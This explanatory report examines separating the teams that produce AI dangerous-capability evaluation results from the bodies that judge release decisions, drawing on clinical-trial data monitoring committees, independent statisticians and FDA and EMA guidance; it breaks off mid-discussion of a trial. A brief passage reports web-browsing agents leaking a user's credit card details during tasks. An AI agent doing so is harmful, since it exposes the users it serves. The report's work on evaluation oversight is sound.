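# Separating those who produce AI evaluation results from those who judge them

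## Why separate those who produce results from those who judge them?

Before an AI developer releases a new model, one team (the producing team) tests it for dangerous abilities and behaviour, scores the tests and writes up the results. When the model is nearly ready, another group inside the company (the review body) uses those results to judge whether it is safe enough to release, safe enough with extra protections, or not safe enough.

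The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, says that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on AI evaluations. It also found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. It therefore matters whether the review body sees the test records themselves or only a summary from colleagues whose own work depends on the launch going ahead. Clinical trials raise much the same problem, and medicine has worked on it for longer.

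### Testing a model

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has knowledge or skills that could do serious harm, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. Some evaluations are fixed sets of questions. In others, the model works as an agent, which means it plans, runs commands and uses tools in a simulated environment until it finishes the task or gives up. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with the model's help to how well they do it with only the internet, for example.

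Each run of a test leaves an evaluation log. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the model had before it acted: the task, the constraints, the tools and any standing instructions. The execution is a loop in which the model writes something (often with visible reasoning), calls a tool, receives the result or an error message, and continues. It can last from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. The outputs are the final answer and its grading. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's instructions and decision too, because a brittle marking rule can produce a misleading score even when the model's behaviour is clear.

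These files can be large. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, publishes an evaluation program named Inspect, and *Log Files*, a page of its documentation, says some logs are several gigabytes. Inspect therefore offers two shortcuts that are much faster to read than the full log. A user can load only the header, which holds general information and the aggregate scores, or a condensed list of the test items, which omits images, long text fields and everything about a score except its value. Neither shortcut includes the message history, though *Log Viewer*, another page of the documentation, says that reading this history carefully is critically important for understanding how well an evaluation is built.

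Developers set thresholds to turn results into action. A threshold is a limit, in numbers or words, that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and triggers a response when a model crosses it. Many thresholds are if-then commitments. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a developer commits to adding stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Someone has to judge whether the evidence shows meaningful help, because the threshold does not define it numerically. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, or that further testing would show they had, so they added safeguards as a precaution.

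The public usually learns of the results from a system card (or model card), a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, tests and known limits. The card is a summary, and the review body's own papers may or may not be more detailed.

### Testing a drug

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), an international standard for trials on people, defines most of the terms needed here. The sponsor is the company or institution that takes responsibility for starting and managing a trial and arranging its funding. Randomisation assigns participants to treatments by chance, to reduce bias. An arm is a group that receives a particular treatment, or none, according to *Arms, Groups, and Cohorts*, a help page of the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Blinding keeps one or more parties from knowing who is in which arm. In a double-blind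 trial, neither the participants nor the investigators (the doctors who run the trial at each site) know, and sponsor staff may not know either.

If a drug is killing people, or saving so many that the other arm ought to have it, somebody should find out before the trial's planned end, but blinding makes this difficult. An interim analysis can reveal such effects. The FDA, the US drug regulator, defines it in its guidance on trial statistics as any analysis that compares the arms for efficacy or safety before the trial is complete. The comparison requires unblinded data, meaning results that show who received what. The FDA gives three grounds for stopping early: the treatment is clearly superior, a relevant difference has become unlikely, or the harms are unacceptable. EUPATI's *Interim analysis*, an entry in a glossary for patients, describes a trial of an implantable device in people who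 had survived life-threatening coronary events. The trial stopped early because deaths from all causes had fallen significantly in the device arm.

Someone has to look at a trial's interim results, but the people running the trial should not. The FDA reasons that knowing the results might change their attitudes, and therefore the kind of patient they recruit. Trials can give the task to a data monitoring committee, a group of experts that reviews the accumulating results and recommends whether to continue, change or stop. Fleming, DeMets and colleagues (2017) write in *Data monitoring committees* that the committee's mission is to protect participants and the trial's integrity, and that it must be independent of the sponsor and the investigators to do so. The committee depends on a separate statistical group to analyze the data and put it in a form it can read, and an independent reporting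 statistician presents that material to the committee.

### From raw record to decision

Put side by side, the two fields share a chain of six links.

| Link | Release of an AI model | Clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | What the model received, did and produced, step by step | Medical notes, laboratory results, patients' own entries, device readings |
| Scoring | A program, another model or a person marks each run | A doctor or expert panel decides whether an event counts, for example as a stroke |
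| Analysis | Someone turns the marks into rates and compares them with a baseline or threshold | A statistician compares the arms |
| Summary | A write-up for the review body | An interim report for the data monitoring committee |
| Judgement | The review body weighs the risk | The committee recommends continuing, changing or stopping |
| Decision | Company leaders, or the review body itself, release, restrict or hold back the model | The sponsor follows the recommendation or does not |

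Different people can be responsible for each link. In a clinical trial, hospitals and doctors create the raw record, the sponsor's statisticians or outside ones analyse it, and the committee is separate from both. An AI developer can handle all six links itself, with its producing team in charge of the first four. Outside evaluators can take over those four for particular tests, though a formal role does not guarantee them much control. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. An internal panel, an advisory committee or a board may make the judgement.

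Information is lost at each stage between running an evaluation and judging its results. An agent's thousands of steps become a pass or a fail, the passes become a percentage, and the percentage becomes a sentence about whether the model is near a threshold. Kirgis and colleagues describe how readers then reason in the other direction, from the score to what the model can do, then to what it would do in real use, and then to whether deployment is safe. Any of these inferences can fail, and a reader who has only the score cannot tell which ones have. Even a careful judge cannot recover the lost information without access to the earlier material.

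In a clinical trial, separation keeps interim results from the sponsor and stops the sponsor from shaping what the committee sees. Keeping results from the sponsor has no obvious counterpart in AI evaluation, because the producing team runs the tests and knows the results, and nobody proposes to blind it. The argument for borrowing from medicine therefore has to rest on stopping that team from shaping what the judges see.

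### How an accurate summary can mislead

A summary can mislead its reader even if no one lies. The writer must choose what to count, what to compare it with and what to leave out, and different defensible choices may give quite different impressions.

Deciding which tasks to count can nearly double a score. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: the official answer contradicted the written policy, the instructions were ambiguous, or the database or the grading was wrong. The usual headline figure is the share of tasks that an agent would solve five times out of five, and the models averaged 20.8% on all 50 tasks but 40.0% once the faulty ones were removed. A writer could report either figure honestly, and someone who had never opened the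 logs would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

The choice of baseline also affects how large a model's effect appears. Suppose, with invented figures, that novices complete 10% of a dangerous laboratory procedure with the internet alone, 30% with last year's model and 35% with the new one. The new model adds 5 percentage points compared with last year's model, or 25 compared with the internet alone. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers state the risk they will tolerate in marginal terms, meaning the risk that a model adds to what existing models or other technologies already pose. This policy is reasonable, but it means that a series of small increases can add up to a large one without any single summary showing it.

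Scoring often leaves out information before anyone starts writing up the results. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that tests of web-browsing agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details online while attempting the task. A table of success rates built on those scores will be accurate but won't show the leak.

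When a team gets a low score on a test of how useful its product is, people look for a bug, but they have less reason to look when the test measures danger, because a low score there allows the launch to proceed. Kirgis and colleagues list several faults that push scores below a model's true ability, including missing tools, over-strict grading and refusals that the scorer marks as failures. In a danger test, each of these faults makes the model look safer, and it can go unnoticed without anyone concealing it. How often this happens at AI developers is an empirical question that this reasoning can't settle.

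Review bodies cannot read every log, because the logs are too long and too numerous and members have other work. Kirgis and colleagues accept that automated log reading, in which one model searches the transcripts of another, brings errors of its own. Somebody will always have to select what the review body reads. Separation can change who selects, what that person stands to gain from the outcome, and whether the review body can check the selection.

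### Judge, analyst and channel

People who call for independent review may have any of three things in mind, and it is possible to have one without the others.

The judge's independence depends on whether members of the review body stand to gain from a release. For outside auditors, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditor and company, and disclosure of financial ties. It also notes that many experts on advanced AI hold equity in the companies that build it, which limits the supply of disinterested judges.

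Analyst independence concerns whoever turns the raw record into the summary. The systematic review *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials* describes a model from medicine in which some statisticians help lead the study and others prepare the interim analyses for the committee. A newcomer may miss problems that the producing team would catch, because that team knows its tests better than anyone. To guard against this, Fleming and colleagues ask that the separate statistical group know the particular study in depth as well as trials in general.

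The channel between analyst and judge is independent if no one with a stake in the launch can edit, delay or filter the analysis on its way to the judge, and if a judge who doubts a figure can ask for another analysis or open the log. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says that internal auditors expect unrestricted access to the data, records, systems and people that bear on their work. It also warns that governance documents show what a company intends rather than how its systems behave.

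When a panel of eminent outsiders with no shares in the company reads slides from the launch team, only the judges are independent. If an analyst with no stake in the release prepares the report, but the draft goes to the product manager for changes before the panel sees it, the channel between analyst and panel is not independent. A committee of employees who all own shares, but who have their own analyst and direct access to the logs, might be harder to mislead than the eminent panel.

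The rest of this report is about the independence of the analyst and of the channel. It starts with medicine, covering how unblinded data reach a monitoring committee without passing through the sponsor, and whether there is evidence that the statistician's independence makes a difference. For AI, it covers what can change between a log and the summary that a reviewer reads, what the review bodies at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers see, and what outsiders found when developers showed them the underlying evidence. It also covers whether any law or standard already requires a separation, what a firewall (rules and technical limits that keep the launch side out of the channel) would look like inside an AI company, and whether the evidence is strong enough to justify building one.

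## How do unblinded data reach a trial's monitoring committee?

The sponsor of a drug trial usually manages the data but should not learn how the treatments compare until the trial ends. The usual solution is to store records of what happened to each patient separately from records of who received which treatment, and to let only a statistician outside the sponsor's trial team combine them.

### Splitting the coordinating centre

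The arrangement grew out of publicly funded research. A 1967 report to the US National Heart Institute set out a model in which a single coordinating centre, often at a university, collected the data from the hospitals and did both the interim and final analyses. When drug companies began to pay for more large trials, they wanted to manage the data themselves, because they would later have to submit the data in the form regulators required.

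Fisher, Roecker and DeMets (2001), in *The Role of an Independent Statistical Analysis Center*, describe a compromise they call the industry-modified NIH model, after the US National Institutes of Health. It divides the coordinating centre into a data management centre and a statistical analysis centre. The data management centre collects and checks the data, and can be part of the sponsor or a contract research organisation, a firm that runs trials for hire. The statistical analysis centre is outside the sponsor and produces the interim analyses for the monitoring committee. The independent reporting statistician works there. All three authors ran such a centre at the University of Wisconsin, and they draw on seven trials. They have direct experience of how the model works, but they also earned their living from it.

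The separation isn't total, because the centre's staff often help to design the trial. Fisher and colleagues recommend this because statisticians who have reviewed the forms and the protocol (the trial's written plan) can prevent problems that would spoil the interim analysis.

### The charter

A monitoring committee works under a charter, a document that fixes its procedures in advance. The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) compares the charter's purpose to that of a protocol, which is to show that nobody rewrote the procedures after seeing the results. Either the sponsor or the committee can draft the charter and seek the other's agreement, but Fisher and colleagues prefer that the analysis centre draft it and the committee approve it.

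*Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the FDA's proposed replacement for the 2006 guidance, gives a longer list of what a charter should contain. Much of the list concerns how information passes between the statistician and the committee. The charter should state who prepares the unblinded analyses and how often, who writes each report, where the reports are stored, how they are delivered, who besides the committee and the statistician can see them, and who may attend which part of a meeting. The committee should agree to all this before the first interim analysis and ideally before the first patient enrols.

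The charter or the protocol also sets the rules for stopping early, which are needed because repeated looks at the data raise the chance of a false alarm. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level still has a 5% chance of showing a difference. With five evenly spaced looks, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a difference rises to about 14%. Statisticians therefore set a stricter boundary for each look to keep the overall chance at 5%. The boundaries are guidelines that the committee can override. If a safety problem has started to appear, for example, the committee might continue the trial past a boundary for benefit.

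A separate interim analysis plan lists every table and graph the committee will receive. The sponsor's statistician can comment on this plan because it contains no results. Fisher and colleagues stress that the contents of the reports can change as the committee's questions change.

### From the hospital to the committee

In a hypothetical trial, 2,000 people with heart disease receive either a new drug or a placebo, 1,000 in each arm. A computer system assigns each patient at random and keeps the randomisation code, the list of who got what. The analysis centre receives this code once, before the trial starts, and the data management centre never receives it.

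During the trial, hospitals send their records to the data management centre, which queries errors and gaps. When an interim analysis is due, the data management centre copies the database on a given date (a data cut) and sends the files, without the treatment assignments, to the analysis centre. Reports of serious side effects often come from a second database, which the sponsor keeps for regulators and may be more up to date. Data from the two databases are hard to merge, so the analysis centre usually presents them in separate chapters.

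The statistician then matches each patient in the files to the randomisation code. Until this point, the sponsor or its contractor has handled all the outcome data, and if those data were altered or incomplete, even an independent analysis would mislead the committee. Fisher and colleagues therefore want the centre to verify the most important items using data it receives separately. In one of their trials, the contractor that ran the randomisation system sent enrolment records directly to the centre. In several others, the doctors faxed the randomisation and main outcome forms to both the centre and the sponsor's side. The centre could then compare the two versions and report any mismatch, and it also received the main outcome sooner.

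The centre produces two versions of the interim report from the merged data. The open report pools the arms and mainly covers how well the trial is running, such as how fast patients are joining, how many drop out and how late the data arrive. The closed report breaks the outcomes down by arm. In the invented trial, the open report might give 90 deaths among 2,000 patients, and the closed report might give 55 deaths on the drug and 35 on the placebo.

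Even the pooled figure can hint at how the drug is doing. A sponsor that expected 35 deaths in the placebo arm could subtract them from the total of 90 and guess from the remaining 55 that the drug was doing badly. The FDA therefore advises in its 2006 guidance that pooled outcome data should go only to people who need them to manage the trial.

The centre sends the closed report to the committee by secure delivery about a week before the meeting. Fisher and colleagues think the report should contain impartial analyses and leave the conclusions to the committee.

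The meeting has two parts as well. The sponsor's representatives, the trial's doctors and sometimes regulators can attend the open session, where they discuss recruitment and data quality and can tell the committee about relevant results from elsewhere. Only the committee and the statistician who prepared the analyses stay for the closed session, where the statistician generally takes the members through the report. If a sponsor insists on having someone in the closed session, the FDA recommends that the committee be able to hold a further session for its members only. After the meeting, the centre's staff collect the reports and check the room for papers left behind.

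### What the committee can ask for

The committee can ask for more than the report it receives. The FDA advised in 2006 that the committee should have easy and timely access to any further data and analyses it considers important. The statistician should also have enough access to the data, and know the trial well enough, to run unplanned analyses. The 2024 draft confirms that these can go beyond the statistical plan that the sponsor filed with the FDA. For example, a committee that sees an odd pattern in the deaths can ask the statistician, who already holds the unblinded data, to break them down by age, hospital or cause.

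A trial of a blood substitute in the 1990s shows how this can work in an emergency. The patients had severe injuries and many could not give consent, so this was one of the few kinds of trial for which US rules require an independent monitoring committee. Before the first planned interim analysis, when there was very little data, the analysis centre noticed more deaths among patients who had received the product and told the committee. Fisher and colleagues report that the sponsor asked every hospital for more data at the committee's request, and that the centre had new files to analyse within 72 hours. The trial suspended enrolment 24 days later.

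In this case the statistician raised the alarm without waiting for a scheduled report, which is hard for someone who only fills in an agreed template. But the committee still needed the sponsor's cooperation to get fresh data, and the sponsor must have realized from the urgent request to every hospital that something might be wrong.

### What the sponsor hears

After most meetings the sponsor learns only that the committee recommends continuing the trial as designed. Fisher and colleagues suggest sending the recommendation in writing within a week, in words that give no hint of which arm is ahead, and they expect a formal written reply. If the committee wants a change, it should send only the data the sponsor needs to make a reasonable decision.

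The sponsor does not have to follow the committee's recommendations. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) says in its *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020) that a sponsor that rejects a recommendation should justify and document its choice. It strongly advises the sponsor to notify regulators and ethics committees if the recommendation was to stop or substantially change the trial. It also warns sponsors not to try to learn results by asking the committee questions.

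When the committee wants to stop a trial and the sponsor's representatives disagree, EMA says the committee can meet in a closed session with outside experts and senior managers who have had no part in the trial, to try to reach a common decision. If they cannot agree, the committee may see no choice but to go to the ethics committee or the regulator.

The committee keeps separate minutes for its open and closed sessions, and the closed minutes normally stay with the committee until the trial is over. The FDA can then ask for them, along with the electronic data behind each interim analysis. In its *Guideline on Data Monitoring Committees* (2005), EMA asks sponsors to include all the committee's reports, open and closed, when they submit the trial to regulators. Regulators can therefore check what the committee knew when it made each recommendation.

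### The trouble with "Group A" and "Group B"

Some people have argued that the committee should see results for "Group A" and "Group B" without learning which group received the drug. A lost report would then reveal less, and the members might judge the results more objectively. The FDA recommended against this in 2006, for reasons the invented trial can illustrate.

Committees require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, so their decision can depend on which group received the drug. Suppose the closed report shows 55 deaths in Group A and 35 in Group B, a difference that would just pass the usual 5% test. If Group A received the drug, the drug may be causing deaths, and the committee might reasonably stop the trial on this evidence. If Group A received the placebo, the drug may be saving lives, but an early result of this strength would not normally justify stopping for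 benefit.

Side effects cause another difficulty. If doctors know that the drug causes bleeding, a table with far more bleeding in Group A shows which group received it. To hide this, the statistician would have to label the groups differently in the bleeding and deaths tables. The committee then couldn't tell whether the group that bled more also had fewer deaths, so it couldn't do its most important task, which is to weigh the treatment's risks against its benefits.

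A common compromise is to print the report with coded labels for the trial arms and send the committee the key separately. The committee can then identify the arms, but a lost report wouldn't reveal them to anyone else.

Coded labels don't keep a sponsor blind. Anyone who reads "55 in A, 35 in B" knows the size of the difference and may be able to guess from the side effects which treatment it favors. In its 2024 draft guidance, the FDA counts data as unblinded once someone reviews them by treatment group, even if the groups are labeled only by code.

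### Who pays the statistician

In the model that Fisher and colleagues describe, the sponsor pays the analysis centre under a contract and also pays the committee's members for their time and travel. The FDA acknowledged in 2006 that an outside statistician under contract to the sponsor may still face some of the pressures that affect an employee. A centre that hopes for another contract has a reason to stay on good terms with the sponsor.

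Some written terms can reduce this pressure. Fisher and colleagues want the contract or agreement to define the centre's duties. Their model charter makes the centre responsible for preparing and distributing the reports, and the sponsor responsible for supplying the necessary data sets. The committee's chair or the centre can also arrange an emergency meeting without telling the sponsor, which reimburses the cost afterwards. Otherwise a sponsor could learn of a crisis from a request for travel money, or delay the meeting by refusing to pay.

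The reporting statistician has less protection against dismissal. The FDA's 2024 draft asks for a written procedure for removing committee members, including how the FDA will learn of the change and the reasons for it. The draft does not treat the reporting statistician as a member, and it neither includes a matching procedure for replacing one nor suggests that the committee should have a say in the replacement. A sponsor and a centre could write such terms into their contract.

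### The two jobs of the firewall

All these rules serve two purposes, and it is easy to run them together because the same statistician is central to both.

One purpose of the process is to keep interim comparisons between trial arms from the sponsor. Early results are unstable, and a company that saw 55 deaths on its drug against 35 in the comparison arm might abandon the drug even though the apparent harm would have disappeared with more patients. A sponsor that hasn't seen the results by arm can also change the trial without suspicion, for example by changing who can enrol when a new diagnostic test comes out halfway through. If the sponsor had seen them, nobody could measure how far they influenced the decision, and the FDA points out that no statistical correction can remove a bias of unknown size.

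Companies still have commercial reasons to look at unblinded data during a trial, such as deciding whether to build a factory or start the next trial. In 2006 the FDA advised them to avoid looking. If the need is compelling, it said, they should limit the damage by discussing the plan with the FDA first and putting their questions in writing, preferably as yes-or-no questions. Only employees who need the answers should receive them, and those employees should take no further part in running the trial.

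The outside statistician's other job is to keep the sponsor from shaping what the committee sees. A sponsor that controlled the closed report could slant it without falsifying any figures. The statistician prevents this by holding the code, writing the report, sending it directly to the committee and answering its questions in person.

Confidentiality and fair reporting can fail independently. A statistician employed by the sponsor might keep the results secret from colleagues but still, out of loyalty or habit, present them as favorably as possible. An outside statistician might write a fair report and then let the results slip to someone from the company.

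The first job is nearly complete if everyone follows the rules, but the second is only partly done. The sponsor still helps decide what data the trial collects, its side cleans the data, and it usually appoints the committee. It may also propose the template for the interim reports. The committee can reject the template, and the centre can check key outcomes against the hospitals' own forms, but neither can easily recover data the trial didn't collect.

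### What regulators ask for

Regulators agree that interim comparisons should stay confidential, but they differ on how independent of the sponsor the statistician must be. ICH E9, the oldest of the documents below, is a 1998 international guideline on trial statistics that the FDA publishes as its own guidance.

| Document | Who may do the interim analysis | What the sponsor may see |
|---|---|---|
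| ICH E9 (1998) | Sponsor staff may, but others working on the trial should stay blind | Comparisons for purposes such as planning other trials, if the protocol sets out the analysis first |
| EMA guideline (2005) | A committee member or someone else; a sponsor employee needs special care | The recommendation, with enough information to act on it |
| FDA guidance (2006) | Preferably an outside group; a sponsor employee only with secure procedures | The open report, and comparisons only in exceptional cases |
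| FDA draft (2024) | Preferably someone outside both the sponsor and the committee | The open report, and the minimum needed to decide on a recommendation |

None of these documents forbids a sponsor's employee from doing the analysis. EMA asks that the committee's procedures name the analyst and explain how that person will prevent leaks, and it calls this especially critical if the analyst works for the sponsor or for the firm that will analyse the final results. In 2006 the FDA generally discouraged using the sponsor's employees, but acknowledged that the trial's main statistician, who knows the study best, had often done the analysis and that this had mostly worked well. If the main statistician does the analysis, the FDA recommends that someone else advise on running the trial from then on.

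The 2024 draft is firmer than the 2006 guidance. It describes an independent, firewalled statistician as the usual arrangement and omits the earlier advice on how a sponsor's own statistician might do the work. It also omits the section on giving sponsors interim results for business planning. However, in July 2026 the FDA's page for the draft still described it as neither final nor in effect, so the 2006 guidance was still current. Both documents are recommendations, and a sponsor can use another approach if it satisfies the law.

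Regulators' reasons for using an outside statistician mostly concern keeping interim results confidential. EMA worries that unblinded results will reach people who run the trial, though it also mentions the analyst's possible conflict of interest. In its longest discussion of the subject, in 2006, the FDA focuses on statisticians who know the interim results and then sit in meetings about changing the trial, where even a facial expression might reveal something. It says much less about a statistician who slants the report in the sponsor's favour. DeMets, Califf and colleagues, responding to an earlier FDA draft, listed the independent statistician's role among the issues that needed more discussion. Trial experts have continued to disagree about whether the statistician must come from outside the sponsor.

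## Does the reporting statistician need to be independent of the sponsor?

In November 2001 the FDA published its first draft guidance on monitoring committees, which recommended an outside reporting statistician. DeMets, Califf and colleagues (2004), in *Issues in regulatory guidelines for data monitoring committees*, note that few trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) used one, and that many company trials didn't either. The paper came out of a workshop on the draft, and its signatories include David DeMets and Thomas Fleming, academic statisticians who favour an outsider; two FDA officials; and Steven Snapinn of Merck, who had defended using the company's own statisticians.

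### The case for an outsider

At the FDA's public meeting on the draft, agency official Jay Siegel gave an example of the problem with letting an unblinded statistician sit in planning meetings. A sponsor is deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on changing a trial. The statistician may know that the change is futile, and everyone else in the room knows that the statistician knows.

*Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (Ellenberg, 2012) gives the example of a trial testing whether a drug improves heart failure. Another study reports that a related drug saved lives but did little for heart failure, so the sponsor considers making survival the main outcome. Suppose the trial's statistician takes part in that decision after seeing that survival strongly favours the drug. Even if the decision was honest, nobody can show that the statistician wouldn't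 have quietly discouraged the change if the survival figures had looked bad. Ellenberg had chaired the FDA group that wrote the draft, so she was defending a position she had helped to form.

Siegel, O'Neill and colleagues (2004) argue in *Independence of the statistician who analyses unblinded data* that using an independent statistician can serve the sponsor's own interest. If the statistician who analyses the unblinded results also helps to run the trial, the sponsor may have less freedom to change the trial later.

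These are good arguments for having two statisticians, but they don't show that one of them must work for somebody else. A company could keep both on its staff and put a firewall between them. But DeMets and colleagues point out that people in the same office can see frequent meetings, or a burst of unscheduled analysis, and guess that something is happening in the trial. They also observed in 2004 that little had been written about what makes such a firewall adequate.

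### The case for an insider

At Merck the unblinded statistician was typically an employee. Snapinn, Cook and colleagues (2004), in *The role of the unblinded sponsor statistician*, argue that an employee knows the treatment, the disease area and the study's aims, and that the company can hold the analysis to its own rigorous standards. They also count confidentiality as an advantage, although it is the main worry of those who want an independent statistician. One reason to agree is that the company doesn't have to send the randomisation code and the data to a contractor.

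Knowledge of the company's databases also matters. A statistician who has worked with them for years is less likely to misread a field or use the wrong version of a file, and such a mistake can mislead a committee as badly as deliberate bias.

*Managing Unblinded Activities Internally* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2026), an account from inside Boehringer Ingelheim, describes the company's internal firewall. A team of two statisticians and three programmers sits in a separate part of the hierarchy from the people who develop drugs. Each study has its own restricted folders, and team members can open data from an ongoing trial only if they support that trial. They present unblinded results to monitoring committees in closed session, and when necessary they can go from a data snapshot to a committee meeting in less than two weeks. The team has worked on about 30 trials since 2017.

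Li and colleagues report consistently positive feedback on the company's firewalled internal team, but they give no error rates or comparison with outside firms. The company still uses the team mainly for non-pivotal trials, which don't supply the main evidence for a drug's approval, because outsiders may distrust a company whose employees see unblinded data.

DeMets and colleagues accept that the reporting statistician must know the trial well: "Independence cannot mean ignorance." Like Fisher and colleagues, they propose involving the outside statistician in designing the trial. The drawback is that somebody has to pay for two well-informed statisticians. *Blinding of study statisticians in clinical trials* (2022) reports that some participants in focus groups at UK trials units recalled funders pushing back on applications that asked for more than one statistician.

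Ellenberg describes a cheaper compromise. The trial's main statistician does the interim analyses as usual, and if anyone proposes a change to the design, a second statistician who hasn't seen the results takes over that decision. This protects the trial's design, but it doesn't stop an employee loyal to the sponsor from making the report slightly too favorable.

By 2012 Ellenberg thought opinion was settling in favour of keeping interim results from the people who run a trial. Most of the literature covered by *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials* also favours an independent statistician, though some contributors object to the cost and the shortage of experienced people. DAMOCLES, a large British project on monitoring committees, saw merit in an independent statistician for some trials but did not recommend one in general, because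 too much insight into the trial could be lost.

### When the outsider does a poor job

DeMets himself later wrote, in *The independent statistician model* (2018), that some outside statistical centres do their job extremely well "but many do not", and called for more training.

In his talk *The Independent Statistician Model*, Kerr reported 20 years of experience and nearly 500 committee meetings. He directed monitoring-committee services at Axio Research, a firm that supplies reporting statisticians. This commercial interest calls for some caution about his criticism of other firms, but he was also frank about his own firm's limits. He said Axio's statisticians know monitoring committees and trial methods well but are not experts in the disease and look up details of the protocol as they need them. Defenders of in-house statisticians had predicted much the same weakness.

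He had heard of centres that sent committees thousands of pages in a hundred separate files. A centre may also prepare two versions of a report, one with made-up treatment assignments, which is safe for the sponsor to see, and one with the real assignments for the committee. He had heard of centres that sent the made-up version to the committee or the real one to the sponsor. Fleming and colleagues describe two trials in which the treatment codes in the report were reversed, so that results for one arm appeared under the other's name. The committees caught the error because they had full access to the data and noticed that the pattern of side effects, benefits and withdrawals made no sense.

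Sponsors can also undermine an outside statistician's work without changing the final report. Kerr said some study teams send only "clean" data, holding back records they haven't finished checking, and that some play down problems in how the trial is running. Some refuse to give the committee even basic figures on whether the drug works.

In what he called "black box" committees, the sponsor's team writes the programs that produce the tables, and the outside statistician only adds the real treatment assignments and runs the programs. The statistician then can't explain how a table defines an event, and can't easily produce a new analysis when the committee asks for one. The sponsor has made most of the choices, even though the statistician is independent on paper. Boehringer's internal team works in a similar way for interim analyses, running programs that the blinded trial team has written.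 The trial team at least hasn't seen the results when it writes the programs, which makes it harder to tailor a table to them.

Kerr's reports ran to about 150 pages, with 30 to 40 rows highlighted because the arms differed. He refused to add a five-page executive summary because committee members might read only that, and he didn't want to decide what went into it. The most important line in a report might be a side effect with no cases in one arm and four in the other, which a summary would probably omit. His highlighting was also a selection, but members could see the unhighlighted rows around it. Some may not have looked, since he knew of members who downloaded the report an hour before the meeting or didn't download it at all.

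### What anyone has measured

The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a US body that promotes better trial practice, surveyed more than 100 sponsors, committee members and staff of statistical centres, and held six focus groups. CTTI's *Data Monitoring Committees Project Expert Meeting* (2015) summarises the results. Committee members wanted to see the table layouts before the first meeting and to be able to ask for changes. They also wanted a statistician who understood the protocol and came to the meetings. The preferred report was about a quarter graphs. Most committee members (92%) had never had formal training for the role.

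The survey also suggested that committees can work independently, with little sponsor contact once the charter is final. But this is how people in the system described it, and a committee that had received a subtly slanted report would probably have said the same. Outsiders can't easily check, because a committee's work often stays confidential after the trial ends. Even charters are hard to study. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a convenience sample of 13.

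No study seems to have compared trials whose reporting statistician worked for the sponsor with trials that used an outsider. The closest is a British study by Iflaifel, Sprange and colleagues (2023), *Developing guidance for a risk-proportionate approach to blinding statisticians within clinical trials*. It examined 179 publicly funded randomised trials and established for 152 of them whether the trial's own statistician had stayed blind until the final analysis. If unblinded statisticians bias trials towards success, their trials should report statistically significant results more often.

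Trials with blinded and unblinded statisticians reported significant results on a main outcome at the same rate, 28% of the 69 blinded trials and 28% of the 83 unblinded ones. After adjustment for other features of the trials, the odds ratio was 1.02, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 2.13. But in the same analysis, trials that failed to blind the patients, the clinicians or the people who assessed outcomes had three times the odds of a significant result (interval 1.16 to 7.78).

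Parker (2023), in *The unblinding of statisticians in clinical trials*, replied that this is weak reassurance. The interval is wide enough to include a halving or a doubling of the odds. The comparison was not randomized, so the trials under each arrangement may have differed in other ways, such as size. And if unblinding had seriously biased only a few trials, the average would not show it. He suggested checking whether trials with unblinded statisticians make more major design changes after recruitment begins, where the harm ought to appear.

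This study also didn't separate unblinded statisticians who were independent of the sponsor from those on its payroll. Its outcome was the published result, so it didn't measure whether monitoring committees received fair reports. The cases for and against an outside statistician therefore both rest on reasoning and experience.

There is some direct evidence that sponsors pressure monitoring committees. Ellenberg recounts that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which sponsored the Women's Health Initiative trials, had representatives in the monitoring sessions and would not let the committee discuss its recommendations without them. At times the institute also pressed the committee on what to recommend, even though it had no drug to sell. It later changed its policy to allow sessions without its staff. The pressure was on the judges, not their statistician, but the episode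 weakens the assumption that only commercial sponsors need watching.

### Two public disputes

The LIGHT trial tested whether naltrexone–bupropion, a weight-loss drug, was safe for the heart in about 9,000 overweight and obese people. It was to continue until 378 of them had a heart attack or stroke, or died from cardiovascular disease. The FDA agreed to consider approval after about a quarter of these events if the data could rule out a doubling of the risk. The rest of the trial would then test for a 40% increase, while the early results stayed confidential.

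Fleming and colleagues describe what happened, using figures from the trial's published report. A hazard ratio compares the rate of events on the drug with the rate on placebo, so a ratio below 1 favours the drug.

| Stage of the trial | Events on the drug | Events on placebo | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of planned events | 35 | 59 | 0.59 |
| Second quarter alone | 55 | 43 | 1.29 |
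| Whole trial, as published | 119 | 124 | 0.95 |

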